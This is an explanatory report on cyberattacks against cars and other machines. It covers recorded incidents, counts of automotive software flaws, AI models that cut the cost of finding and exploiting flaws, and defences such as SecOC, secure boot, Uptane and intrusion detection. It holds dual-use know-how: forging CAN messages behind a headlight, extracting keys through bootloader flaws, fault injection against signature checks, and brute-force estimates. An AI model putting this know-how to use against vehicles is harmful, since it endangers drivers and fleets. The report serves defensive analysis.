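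Ground beacons, radar and, for a ship, the depth of the water or a bearing on a lighthouse give positions whose errors don't build up over time. They help only where they are available and when somebody checks them. The yacht's crew could in principle have checked their position by other means, but their display looked plausible, so they had no reason to. A small drone may have neither a good inertial system nor a crew. Its designers can add a camera that recognises the ground below, although attackers can deceive cameras too.

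Experiments on pilots are at an early stage. Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, put 30 student pilots through three spoofing scenarios in a simulated Cessna 172. The view from the window stayed accurate while the instruments were wrong, so pilots had a chance of noticing the attack by comparing the two, which an airline crew flying in cloud cannot do. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) tested 30 Airbus A320 pilots, who flew without a full second crew member. They knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which attack would come or when. Pilots who expect trouble probably suspect their instruments sooner than a crew on an ordinary flight, so such a study is likely to overestimate how well crews would cope.

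Crews have the least opportunity to check a TCAS alert, because a real conflict gives them only seconds and the rules require them to obey before they have found the other aircraft. If crews learned to wait for confirmation, fake aircraft would be less of a threat, but the danger of hitting a real one would increase. The controller can see that radar shows no other aircraft but can't overrule the alert.

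Most of the remaining defences are therefore on the ground. Longo and colleagues estimate that, within an hour of the first alert at Washington, their method could have identified the general area the signals came from. The method works only when the phantom poses as an old transponder, because alerts about modern ones do not include a direction or distance. The researchers propose that aircraft broadcast both for every threat, and for traffic advisories as well as resolution advisories. Authenticating the replies would go further, but many aircraft would keep their old equipment for years, and a forger could pretend to be one of them as long as TCAS had to protect airliners from them.

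## Recorded attacks and counts of known flaws

Apart from the false satellite signals that airliners now encounter on routine flights, most of the takeovers described so far were carried out by researchers who owned the machine or had its owner's consent. Hostile attackers have also taken control of machines, and the best-documented cases involve industrial equipment and parked cars.

### Five attacks with real victims

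| Attack | How the attacker got access | Motive | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage system, Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000 | Radio equipment and knowledge from a former job | A grudge | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage in parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel |
| Car dealer, Austin, Texas, 2010 | A former colleague's password | Revenge for losing a job | More than 100 cars that would not start or kept sounding their horns |
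| Three electricity distributors, Ukraine, 2015 | Passwords stolen with the help of infected email attachments | Sabotage by a state, according to US prosecutors | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia, 2017 (Triton) | A long intrusion through the company's networks | Unknown; US prosecutors blame an employee of a Russian state institute | Two unplanned shutdowns |
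| Keyless car thefts, made public in 2023 | A cable connected behind the headlight | Money | Stolen cars |

Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at Maroochy's sewage pumping stations. After he resigned, the council turned him down for a job. He then drove around the district with a two-way radio, a laptop and a control computer of the type used in the stations, and sent false commands at least 46 times. The equipment could not distinguish his messages from the council's. Pumps did not run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer. Engineers spent weeks looking for faults in the new installation before they suspected sabotage.

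The Austin dealer sold cars to people with poor credit and fitted each one with a device that could block the ignition or sound the horn if the buyer fell behind on payments. Staff controlled the devices through a website. When the dealer laid off a 20-year-old employee, it closed his account, but he used a colleague's password to get back in. He found a list of all 1,100 customers and began working through it in alphabetical order. The dealer blamed the first complaints on mechanical trouble, and the attack continued for about five days, until the dealer changed every password. The device could not stop a running engine, so the attack was level 2 on the scale of outcomes, but one person with no special skill reached about a tenth of the fleet.

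The attackers in Ukraine spent months inside the distributors' office networks collecting passwords, including those that let engineers work from home. On 23 December 2015 they logged in to the control systems and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations while operators watched the cursor move on their screens. They also damaged the devices that relay commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

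Triton targeted a safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts a plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The intruders reached the workstation used to program the controllers and loaded their own code, using a flaw the manufacturer had not known about. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked this, but somebody had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down safely, which exposed the intrusion. A shutdown two months earlier had been mistaken for an equipment fault. Nobody outside the group knows whether the intruders meant to cause an explosion.

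In the car thefts, the thieves pull away part of the bumper, unplug a headlight and connect a device to the CAN wiring behind it. The device sends forged messages reporting that a valid key is present, and the car unlocks and starts. After thieves took a colleague's Toyota, the engineer Ken Tindell analysed one of these devices and found about ten dollars' worth of electronics hidden in the case of a portable speaker. Sellers were asking up to €5,000 for the device. These thefts exploit the missing authentication that researchers first demonstrated in 2010, though they are not remote takeovers because the thief has to touch the car.

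Former insiders carried out two of the five attacks, two depended on other people's passwords (Austin counts in both groups), and one required physical access. Triton is the only attack outside these groups and the only one that used a previously unknown software flaw. Five famous cases are not a representative sample, but a commercial count suggests a similar pattern. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a report by the security company Upstream that links 49.5% of attacks in the automotive sector to software flaws, so attackers used other means in about half.

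### 413 flaws, 17 of them on the list of exploited ones

Catalogues of flaws therefore leave out much of what attackers do, but they do show where the software is weak. In September 2026, Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published a study in *Software Quality Journal* of 413 flaws in automotive software. They took them mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, for the period from January 2022 to September 2024. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, gives the breakdown:

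| Where the flaw was | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| External applications, such as phone apps and web services | 36.2% | 150 |
| Chips and embedded software | 23.5% | 97 |
| Telematics | 14.8% | 61 |
| Everything else | 25.5% | 105 |

*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating. That rating describes the harm to the software and its data, not whether an attacker could move the car.

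Basu's group also checked how many flaws had been exploited. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and it listed only 17 relevant to cars from the study period. Most of the 413 flaws did not appear in any of the sources on exploitation that the team consulted.

The small number is only partly reassuring, because CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and cars rarely produce such evidence. The catalogue would also have missed the Austin attack, which used a borrowed password rather than a software flaw. But the 17 entries may overstate the danger to cars. Phones and office equipment use some of the same chips and code, so an entry does not necessarily mean that someone exploited the flaw in a vehicle.

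Basu and colleagues used five scanning tools to examine 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in their products or to develop them, and identified 827 vulnerable libraries. A library is ready-made code that programmers include in their own software. A project may contain a vulnerable library without ever running the faulty part, so the 827 libraries still need to be checked. The team acknowledges that the 20 projects may not represent the industry, that scanning tools make mistakes, and that they sorted the flaws by hand. Basu told Öz that the study can't establish what share of cars an attacker could hack.

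### How much has moved to apps and the cloud

Basu's group found that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with research covering 2010 to 2019. If the newer share is the 36.2%, the earlier one was about 13%. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes the change as a shift from the car's own computers to the services around it.

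Part of that shift may come from how companies report flaws. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024. Chips and embedded software accounted for 334 of them in 2019 but only one in the first nine months of 2024. They attribute the 2019 peak to a large number of reports about Qualcomm chips. Chips can't have lost nearly all their flaws in five years, so manufacturers probably changed how they reported or described them.

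This matters because a category's share rises when the number of other flaws falls. In Basu and Staron's figures, external applications made up 6% of all flaws from 2018 to 2021 and 32% from 2022 onwards. Without chips and embedded software, the shares are 28% and 41%, so much of the change in the percentages comes from that one category nearly disappearing. The number of flaws in external applications still grew from 64 to 168, even though the second period was shorter.

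The two studies also have different totals for January 2022 to September 2024, with 530 flaws in Basu and Staron's table and 413 in the 2026 study. The total depends heavily on which flaws are counted as automotive. Basu and Staron searched the database for keywords and had to exclude "audio" from the results for "Audi", and entries that called a piece of software the "vehicle" for an attack. Such a search also misses a flaw in a general-purpose library if the description doesn't mention cars. The comparison with the previous decade is even less reliable, because the researchers who sorted the older flaws used different categories. Basu's team tried to correct for this by applying the earlier method to its own records, and the external share still increased.

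The increase in SQL injection also supports the shift. Basu and Staron found ten cases from 2018 to 2021 and 77 from 2022 onwards. This database error, which opened Spireon's administration site to Curry's group, occurs in web software and hardly ever in a brake controller. Wang and colleagues analysed Chinese contests and used different categories from Basu and Staron, but both studies, with quite different methods, found more than a third of the weaknesses outside the vehicle.

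### Why attacks on moving cars seem rare

Researchers have been able to interfere with a moving car from a distance for more than ten years, yet none of the five recorded attacks did so. Security specialists usually explain this by a lack of profit, the cost of attacking each model, or poor detection. Cheaper tools would lower that cost but would not give attackers a way to profit. If the explanation is poor detection, such attacks may already be happening.

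Thieves want the car and fraudsters want the customer's data, so neither gains anything by applying a stranger's brakes. Criminals who want to extort money from a carmaker can encrypt its office computers, which requires no knowledge of cars. This explains why organised crime avoids taking control of cars remotely, but money was the motive in only one of the five cases above. Dismissed employees and governments also attack machines, and a government that wanted to kill a particular driver would not care about profit.

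The effort required is a better explanation for these attackers. Miller and Valasek spent most of a year on the Jeep alone, while researchers broke into carmakers' servers much more quickly but gained no control of brakes or steering. This difference would explain the absence of attacks on moving cars without assuming that nobody wants to carry one out. The explanation would no longer hold if manufacturers added driving commands to their online services.

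Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, because detection is poor. In three of the five cases, at Maroochy, in Austin and in Saudi Arabia, the people operating the equipment first blamed a fault, even though they had reason to investigate. A driver whose car brakes for no reason takes it to a garage, and a study at the University of Skövde in Sweden found that many garages know too little about cyberattacks. In a press release carried by idw, a science news service, Marcus Nohlberg of that university warns that attackers could get into much of the vehicle fleet and may already have done so, though that last point is a possibility he can't rule out rather than a finding. Crash recorders help little, because they typically store a few seconds of speed and pedal data and not the messages on the car's wiring.

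Poor detection can hide a single attack but not a long series of them. The Austin dealer realized what was happening after a hundred customers had complained. If somebody were disabling brakes every week, investigators would by now have had many chances to find a manipulated car. Attacks on moving cars are therefore probably rare, though nobody can say how many there have been. Social scientists have contributed little to the question. In the World Economic Forum's *Your car might be at risk from cyberattacks* (2020), the criminologist Thomas Holt called the social side of the subject "extremely relevant and under-examined".

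### One bad day against many small ones

A low number of past attacks is a poor measure of the danger if many cars can fail at once. Cars from different manufacturers share parts, so a method that works on one model may work on others (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*). Manufacturers also share standards. Researchers at Georgia Tech found seven previously unknown flaws in the next generation of standards for connecting a car's computers, and attackers could use them to control driver-assistance functions (Georgia Tech, 2026, *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology*). The core rules of the new standard also retain every known weakness of the older versions. The strongest link between cars is the backend servers they connect to. In December 2024 it emerged that a single badly protected cloud service had exposed data, including precise locations,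 from about 800,000 of the Volkswagen group's electric cars.

The following example uses invented numbers for ten million cars. In the first column, each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being attacked separately. In the other two columns, nothing happens in most years, but a single event may affect a million cars at once.

| | Separate incidents | Fleet-wide event, 0.01% chance a year | Fleet-wide event, 1% chance a year |
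|---|---|---|---|
| Cars affected each time | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number of cars affected per year | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance of ten years without any attack | Practically zero | 99.9% | 90.4% |

The first two columns have the same average but different consequences. A country can deal with a hundred disabled cars spread over a year, but a million disabled on one morning would block ambulances and repair trucks. Each disabled car would then cause more harm than it would alone.

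The last row is the real difficulty for anyone who relies on the record. If *p* is the yearly probability of a fleet-wide event, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Ten years without a disaster can rule out frequent disasters, but that record is too short to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Ten such years are almost as likely if the annual chance of a disaster is 1% as if it is 0.01%, although the average damage is a hundred times greater at the higher rate. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after those ten years, give the lower one a probability of only about 52%. Even if the annual chance were 5%, ten years would pass without a disaster about 60% of the time.

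Critics can fairly object that this argument works for any invented catastrophe, because enough victims outweigh a tiny probability. To answer them, we can split the probability into parts that we can check against evidence. Someone has to break into a fleet's backend, that person has to be hostile, and the service has to pass on a harmful command to a large number of cars. Researchers have repeatedly broken into fleet backends. If ten flaws that allowed this appeared across the industry each year, and a hostile person got to one in a thousand before it was fixed, the chance of a hostile break-in would be about 1% a year.

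The last part is the weakest, because nobody has tested it and most of today's commands can't harm a moving car. Only some of the cars would be moving. If one in twenty was, an order to brake would affect 50,000 of the million, and an order that prevents starting would affect the rest. The shared connection also helps the defenders, because a manufacturer can fix the flaw for the whole fleet at once, as the two carmakers did in about two hours in 2026. The correlated-risk argument shows that the small number of past incidents is a poor reason to let a backend control driving, but it doesn't show that a disaster is likely.

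### Does AI make attacks cheaper?

One explanation for why attacks are rare is that they take a lot of skilled work, but AI models now do a good deal of that work. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, distinguishes between finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a way for an attacker to make use of the flaw.

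For exploits, the group combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. One of the results comes from Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement on attacks that need many steps in sequence.

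Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may reflect the amount of searching as well as the model's ability. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer discusses the finding in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Other AI tools had already searched the same code, so the result reflects the state of curl more than AI's ability to find flaws in less carefully maintained software.

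*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of the situation as of November, finds that AI agents can now discover, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. The number of newly published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Less than 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder, but most don't name any tool. Severe flaws at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, which matters for cars because they contain a lot of old code.

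The expected wave of attacks has not appeared in these records. The typical time between the publication of a flaw and the first recorded attack has not shortened, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI. They say that defenders may have coped with the increase, or that attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

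Restricting access to the best models delays attackers only briefly. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, appeared four months after Mythos Preview and produced complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand concluded that it is no longer possible to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

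### Results on vehicle and embedded software

Most of these figures come from browsers, operating systems and open-source libraries. The evidence on software inside machines is thinner.

Petrovic, Jeddou and Ben Fraj (2026), in *CyberLLM*, wrote nine modules of the kind that run on a car's control units and planted 47 flaws among them. A conventional scanner with fixed rules found 34% of the flaws. Adding a language model raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on the modules that contained no flaws. But the researchers made the modules for the test and had the source code, while an outsider attacking a real control unit usually has only the compiled program.

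*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It describes agents examining the firmware of small commercial devices. They identified the open-source projects that the firmware probably contained, checked whether known flaws in those projects were still present, and then looked for new ones. This approach is sensible because manufacturers often ship an old copy of a project and don't keep up with its fixes. The agents did find flaws, but they couldn't pinpoint them reliably unless people told them how to validate each one, and the firmware was too large for them to process at once.

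*Mjolnir* (2026) uses agents to look for flaws in root-of-trust firmware, the code that checks the rest of a device's software at start-up. In the Nissan Leaf attack, a weakness at that point let the intruder keep access after a restart. *Mjolnir* tests each suspected flaw to confirm it, but on simulated parts supplied with the project rather than on a finished device.

Two companies that sell protection against such flaws make bolder claims. VicOne's *28 Zero-Day Findings in Less Than Two Days* reports 28 previously unknown flaws found with AI assistance in robotics research. Upstream's *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities* cites an analysis of 39 flaws published over ten days in spring 2026. Of these, 18 were in automotive and embedded software, including programs that read CAN messages and build diagnostic requests. The analysis doesn't show that AI found those 18, and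 many of the projects Upstream names are open-source tools that may not be in any production car.

No agent in these experiments completed all three steps of an attack on a vehicle. AI probably saves the most effort on the first two, entering the head unit and getting past the gateway, because they mostly involve reading code. For the third, finding out which message turns the wheel, an attacker still needs the car or its parts and has to test messages without wrecking them. AI might cut a year's work on a Jeep to a few months, but nobody has measured this.

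AI is likely to make attacks on backends easier before other attacks, because they require no car until the last moment. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) illustrates how little skill it now takes to search for flaws. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models and in six hours found a critical flaw in a plug-in that runs on more than 40,000 websites. Dealer portals and owners' apps depend on the same kind of web software, and the mistakes that Curry and others found in them were often simpler than browser flaws. The dismissed employee in Austin needed a colleague's password, but someone in the same position today could ask a model to look for another way in.

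Manufacturers can run the same models on their own code, and with an advantage, since they have the source. Lbath and colleagues found that flaws reported by the owners of the software rose 2.8 times in 2026, against 1.6 times for those reported by outsiders. A carmaker often doesn't own the code in its cars, though, because suppliers wrote it. It also has to get the repair into the vehicle. If the time needed for a repair stays the same, the number of known but unrepaired flaws rises in step with the number of reports:

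open flaws = reports per month × months to repair.

A company that receives 10 reports a month and takes four months to fix each flaw has 40 reports open at any time. If it receives 23 a month, in line with the general rise in 2026, it has 92 open. Lbath and colleagues put the typical repair time in one large disclosure programme at 96 to 119 days each year since 2016, and the vendor of the KARR device took 18 months.

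Publishing the repair can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the new software with the old to see what changed. AI has shortened that work to hours in demonstrations on web browsers. Most browsers update themselves within days, but a car may remain exposed for years if its owner has to visit a dealer or install an app for a device they don't know they have.

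## Engineering defences and how they have held up under test

Because repairs reach many cars late, manufacturers also need defences that limit what an intruder can do with an unrepaired flaw. Most of these defences protect one step of the attack path, so an intruder who gets past one should still meet another.

### Gateways and separated networks

A gateway lets only listed messages pass between two networks. The brake unit's speed reading may go to the radio, which adjusts its volume to the speed, but nothing from the radio should reach the brakes. This filtering is cheap and needs no change to the other control units. It also keeps a flood of junk messages on the network where it began.

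The gateway's list can't block all messages to the brakes, because workshops need to send diagnostic commands and new software to every unit. On basic CAN, the gateway also can't verify that a permitted message came from the right unit. If it lets the parking system send steering commands, an intruder who controls the parking system can send them too.

In the best-known break-ins, on the Jeep and the 2016 Tesla, researchers bypassed the filter by replacing the software of the component meant to separate the car's networks. They could do this because the component accepted new firmware from anyone. On the Nissan Leaf, the filtering itself was too loose. A gateway therefore needs protection for its own software at least as much as it needs good filtering rules.

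gHale reports that Srijita Basu, whose group counted the 413 automotive flaws, advises carmakers to keep driving controls strictly separate from infotainment. Complete separation is expensive. *Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on attacks and defences, notes that the wiring harness is already one of a car's most costly components and its third heaviest, after the engine and chassis. Some researchers have proposed relays that cut off the part of the bus where an attack originates, but these would also disconnect the healthy units on that part.

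A filter also does not stop someone who connects to the wires behind it. Greg Hogan and Willem Melching considered that route when they studied a Toyota with a gateway between the lane-keeping camera and the power steering. If only the gateway had checked the camera's messages, a device behind it could have forged them. But the steering unit checked the messages itself, using message authentication.

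### Message authentication

Cars that authenticate their internal messages usually use Secure Onboard Communication, or SecOC, a scheme from AUTOSAR, an association of carmakers and suppliers. The sender and receivers share a secret key. The sender feeds the key, the message's identifier, its data and a counter into a cipher, which produces a 128-bit code. Anyone who alters or forges a message without the key will almost certainly send the wrong code.

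The counter, or freshness value, stops an attacker from reusing a recorded message. Both sides keep the full counter, but the message carries only its last few bits. Suppose a receiver last accepted number 1,000 and the next message carries the last eight bits of 1,001, which equal 233. The receiver finds the next number above 1,000 that ends in those bits, which is 1,001, and checks the code using that number. If an attacker replays the same message when the receiver has reached 1,050, the next number with that ending is 1,257. The code for 1,257 is different, so the receiver rejects the replay.

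A classic CAN message has eight bytes, or 64 bits, for data, and the full code alone would need twice that. AUTOSAR therefore lets manufacturers send only the first part of it. If *n* bits remain, a random guess succeeds with probability

*P* = 2⁻ⁿ,

and an attacker who makes *r* guesses a second needs 2ⁿ / *r* seconds to try every possible code. With 24 bits there are 16,777,216 codes, which take up to about 4.7 hours at 1,000 guesses a second. The table compares the three profiles in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) with two longer codes. The last row uses CAN FD, a newer version of the bus with room for 64 bytes.

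| Scheme | Code | Counter bits sent | Room left for data | Time to try every code at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecOC Profile 1 | 24 bits | 8 | 4 of 8 bytes | 4.7 hours |
| SecOC Profile 2 | 24 bits | 0 | 5 of 8 bytes | 4.7 hours |
| SecOC Profile 3 | 28 bits | 4 | 4 of 8 bytes | 3.1 days |
| 64-bit code on classic CAN | 64 bits | 0 | None | 585 million years |
| 128-bit code on CAN FD | 128 bits | 16 | 46 of 64 bytes | About 10²⁸ years |

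The attacker is certain to succeed within 4.7 hours only if the correct code stays the same while they work through the list. A running counter keeps changing the code, so earlier failures don't improve the odds of the next guess. The attacker then has a 50% chance of success after about 3.2 hours and a 63% chance after 4.7. A receiver can also be set to recheck a failed code against the next counter values, in case it has missed some messages. If it tries four values, each forged message has four chances, and the time needed for a 63% chance falls to about 1.2 hours.

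In practice, guessing is harder than these times suggest. Sending a thousand messages a second would use roughly a quarter of the capacity of a typical 500 kbit/s bus, which is easy to notice. A correct guess also gets only one message accepted. That may be enough to unlock a door, but steering a car takes a steady stream of commands, and the attacker would have to guess a new code for each.

AUTOSAR points out that the US standards agency NIST considers codes of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. On classic CAN, a code of that length would fill a message's whole data field. *CANTO* (2019) calculates that even Profile 1, which uses a shorter code, takes up half of the field. A message with more than four bytes of data then has to be split in two, which adds traffic to a bus that may already be busy.

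CAN FD removes most of this constraint. In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, 2026), a separate device recorded scripted torque commands for motorway driving and replayed them during braking. The unprotected receiver obeyed every replay, while the protected one rejected them all and still accepted every genuine command. In simulation, the protection added about 1.3 microseconds per message, less than 1% of the message's transmission time. Both ends of the link ran on a single chip on a laboratory bench, so the test is weak evidence of how the protection would perform in a whole car with units from many suppliers.

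The same design can also make a receiver reject genuine messages after a restart. The receiver must remember its counter through a power cut, or an attacker could restart it and replay old messages. Writing every value to permanent memory would wear the memory out, so the receiver stores a number somewhat ahead of the current one and resumes from there. It may then reject up to 1,536 genuine messages. At 100 messages a second, that means about 15 seconds without valid commands if the sender kept running, which would be unacceptable for brakes. Storing a number closer to the current one cuts the loss to 24 messages but requires far more frequent writes.

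Authentication also complicates repairs. Certain replacement control units can't communicate until the garage writes a security key to them, according to Toyota's dealer bulletin *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020).

Faster chips and longer messages don't solve the problem of shared keys. CAN is a broadcast network, so every unit that needs to check a message normally has the same key as the sender, and a compromised receiver can use it to forge the sender's messages. Separate keys for each pair of units would prevent this, but the sender would then have to transmit the same reading several times. Serag and colleagues formally analysed the security layers for two possible successors to CAN and found that they also protect only against outsiders who lack the key. Even separate keys don't help if an intruder controls the genuine sender, because the false readings then carry valid codes.

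An authentication code also does not stop an attacker from flooding the bus. Of the 107 papers on defences in the review by Serag and colleagues, 88 focus on protecting messages from forgery or alteration, and only five focus on keeping the bus available.

### Keys in a Toyota's steering unit

Hogan and Melching's Toyota was a RAV4 Prime, one of the first cars with SecOC, according to Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024). They wanted to connect openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that has to send its own steering commands, but SecOC's authentication blocked it.

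In *My Car, My Keys*, Hogan and Melching report that they spent more than 250 hours analysing the steering unit's software and found no real error in how it checked codes. They got the keys from the unit's ordinary memory, where they were stored unencrypted. A weakness in the bootloader, the small program that installs new software, let the researchers run code that read them out. Foster and Koscher had warned in 2015 about units that protect secrets in permanent memory but expose the working copies. Toyota had blocked the normal diagnostic command for reading the keys, and this protection worked until the researchers could run their own code.

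Each car had different keys, so taking one steering unit apart did not unlock those in other cars. The researchers needed a method that worked on an intact car, and they found one that uses the car's diagnostic connection. An intruder who had already taken over another unit in the car might be able to use the same method if the gateway let the commands through, but nobody has demonstrated this.

Newer Toyota units keep the keys in a hardware security module, a protected part of the chip that computes codes without revealing the key. As of August 2026, the old method of extracting keys generally didn't work on these units, according to optskug's *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a log of the openpilot community's attempts. Owners instead altered the steering software to skip the check that uses the key, so they didn't need to extract it. This worked on a 2024 RAV4 Prime and a 2026 Sienna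 built in China, but failed attempts on other cars left some steering units difficult or impossible to restore.

### Signed software and secure boot

Code signing is meant to prevent that kind of change. The manufacturer signs its software with a private key that never leaves the company, and the car holds a public key that can check signatures but can't produce them. An attacker who reads out the car's key therefore still can't sign altered software. Signatures would suit CAN messages for the same reason, but the receiver needs the complete signature, which is far too long for the eight bytes of data a CAN message carries.

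A unit can check the signature when it installs an update, every time it starts, or both. The check at start-up, called secure boot, begins with code that nobody can change. That code verifies the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the application. Hogan and Melching write that control units typically skip the start-up check because it takes too long. In those units, altered software that gets past the check at installation stays in place.

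JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technical officer, told WIRED that the company had been working on code signing for months and brought it forward after Keen Lab's 2016 break-in. Keen Lab got past the signature check a year later, but to do so it had to find an additional flaw, which Tesla could then repair. A signature proves only who released the software. It doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a mistake in a genuine program, or from installing an old signed version with a known flaw if the car accepts downgrades.

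Because Tesla's software was secure, some researchers turned to attacking the hardware. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip with a brief change in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse while it checks a signature. The processor may then skip an instruction and continue as if the check had succeeded. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the infotainment computer of a Tesla Model 3. The attack required physical access to the car, and its aims included activating features locked by software. The researchers also extracted the key that identifies the car to Tesla's network, according to Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3*. Later that year, members of the team successfully attacked Tesla's Autopilot computer, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports.

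Gateways are vulnerable to fault injection too. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy Fault Injection Attacks against Secure Automotive Bootloaders*, ran their own code on gateway units from Volkswagen and BMW by disturbing the signature check during an update. They didn't modify the hardware, and randomly chosen pulse settings worked within a reasonable time. They concluded that the industry needs to revise its standard process for secure updates.

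Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, argue that such attacks matter even though they require the car, or at least its parts, because the attacker may extract keys that work on other cars. Equipment for inducing voltage faults starts at tens of dollars, and anyone can buy a used control unit and work on it for as long as they like. If the manufacturer put the same key in every car, extracting it from a scrapped part puts the whole fleet at risk, whereas a key unique to one car endangers only that car. By 2016, researchers had used standard programming tools to read shared master keys out of one manufacturer group's control units, which let them copy an owner's remote control after intercepting a single signal.

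Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks. In seven of them, the attackers got in through debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update functions. Breier and Hou chose the ten cases themselves, so the proportion isn't an estimate for all attacks, but it supports their advice to lock debugging ports and list shared keys before paying for specialist tests. Wang and colleagues found equally basic lapses in the Chinese contests. Weak or unencrypted passwords, leaked information and interceptable communications accounted for 34% of the flaws, and some cars still had flaws that had known fixes since 2017.

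### Over-the-air updates

A manufacturer that can update cars remotely can fix security flaws without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. Tesla even used an update to fix a flaw that Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues had found in its key fobs. Owners could install the new fob software themselves from the car.

The update channel is the most valuable part of the backend to an attacker, because an update can replace the car's software and so isn't limited to the functions in the owner's app. An attacker with enough control of the channel could change how the brakes behave on every car that accepts the attacker's update. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) lists forged firmware among the consequences of losing the keys that protect a car's software.

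A single signing key on an internet-connected server would be convenient, because each car needs an individual answer about which software to install. But whoever broke into the server could then sign anything. Uptane, an open design that New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed with US government funding, divides the job between two collections of signed records:

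1. The image repository describes every approved piece of software, including its version and a digital fingerprint of its contents. The manufacturer or supplier signs these descriptions with offline keys, stored on equipment with no connection to the internet.
2. The director repository receives a list of what a particular car has installed and chooses what it should install next. It signs its instructions with online keys, because it has to answer cars at any hour.
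3. The car's main update computer downloads both sets of records and installs the software only if they agree. It also checks dates and version numbers, so that an attacker can't pass off an old release as the latest.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do to a car that checks both sets of records |
|---|---|
| The online keys | Withhold updates or order an unsuitable combination of genuine software |
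| The offline keys | Sign malicious software, but not instruct cars to install it |
| Both | Install malicious software across the fleet |

Uptane lets small control units that lack the power or memory for the full check verify only the director's signature. An attacker who has the online keys and controls the car's main update computer could therefore send such a unit malicious software. Manufacturers also have to keep the offline keys offline, which slows releases and requires staff to fetch a key and approve each new image, sometimes with several people signing.

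Even perfect key storage can't stop a company from signing malicious or faulty code. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code to a network-management product before its maker signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the result. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. Carmakers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small group of cars first and checking for problems before sending it to the rest. But if the update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, the delay leaves the other cars exposed.

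### Detecting intruders on the bus

An intrusion detector monitors the bus for abnormal traffic. It can check content, such as a speed that jumps from 30 to 130 km/h in a tenth of a second, or timing, since most CAN messages arrive at regular intervals. Other detectors identify each control unit by small differences in its voltage or clock. Manufacturers can add a detector without changing the existing units, which makes it attractive for cars that lack authentication.

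One detector that uses context to identify replayed messages caught 92% to 99% of them, according to figures that Krishnamoorthy and Nandha cite. Even the lower rate is enough to notice an attack, because an attacker usually has to send many messages, but a system that relied on the detector to block them would still let through up to eight in every hundred.

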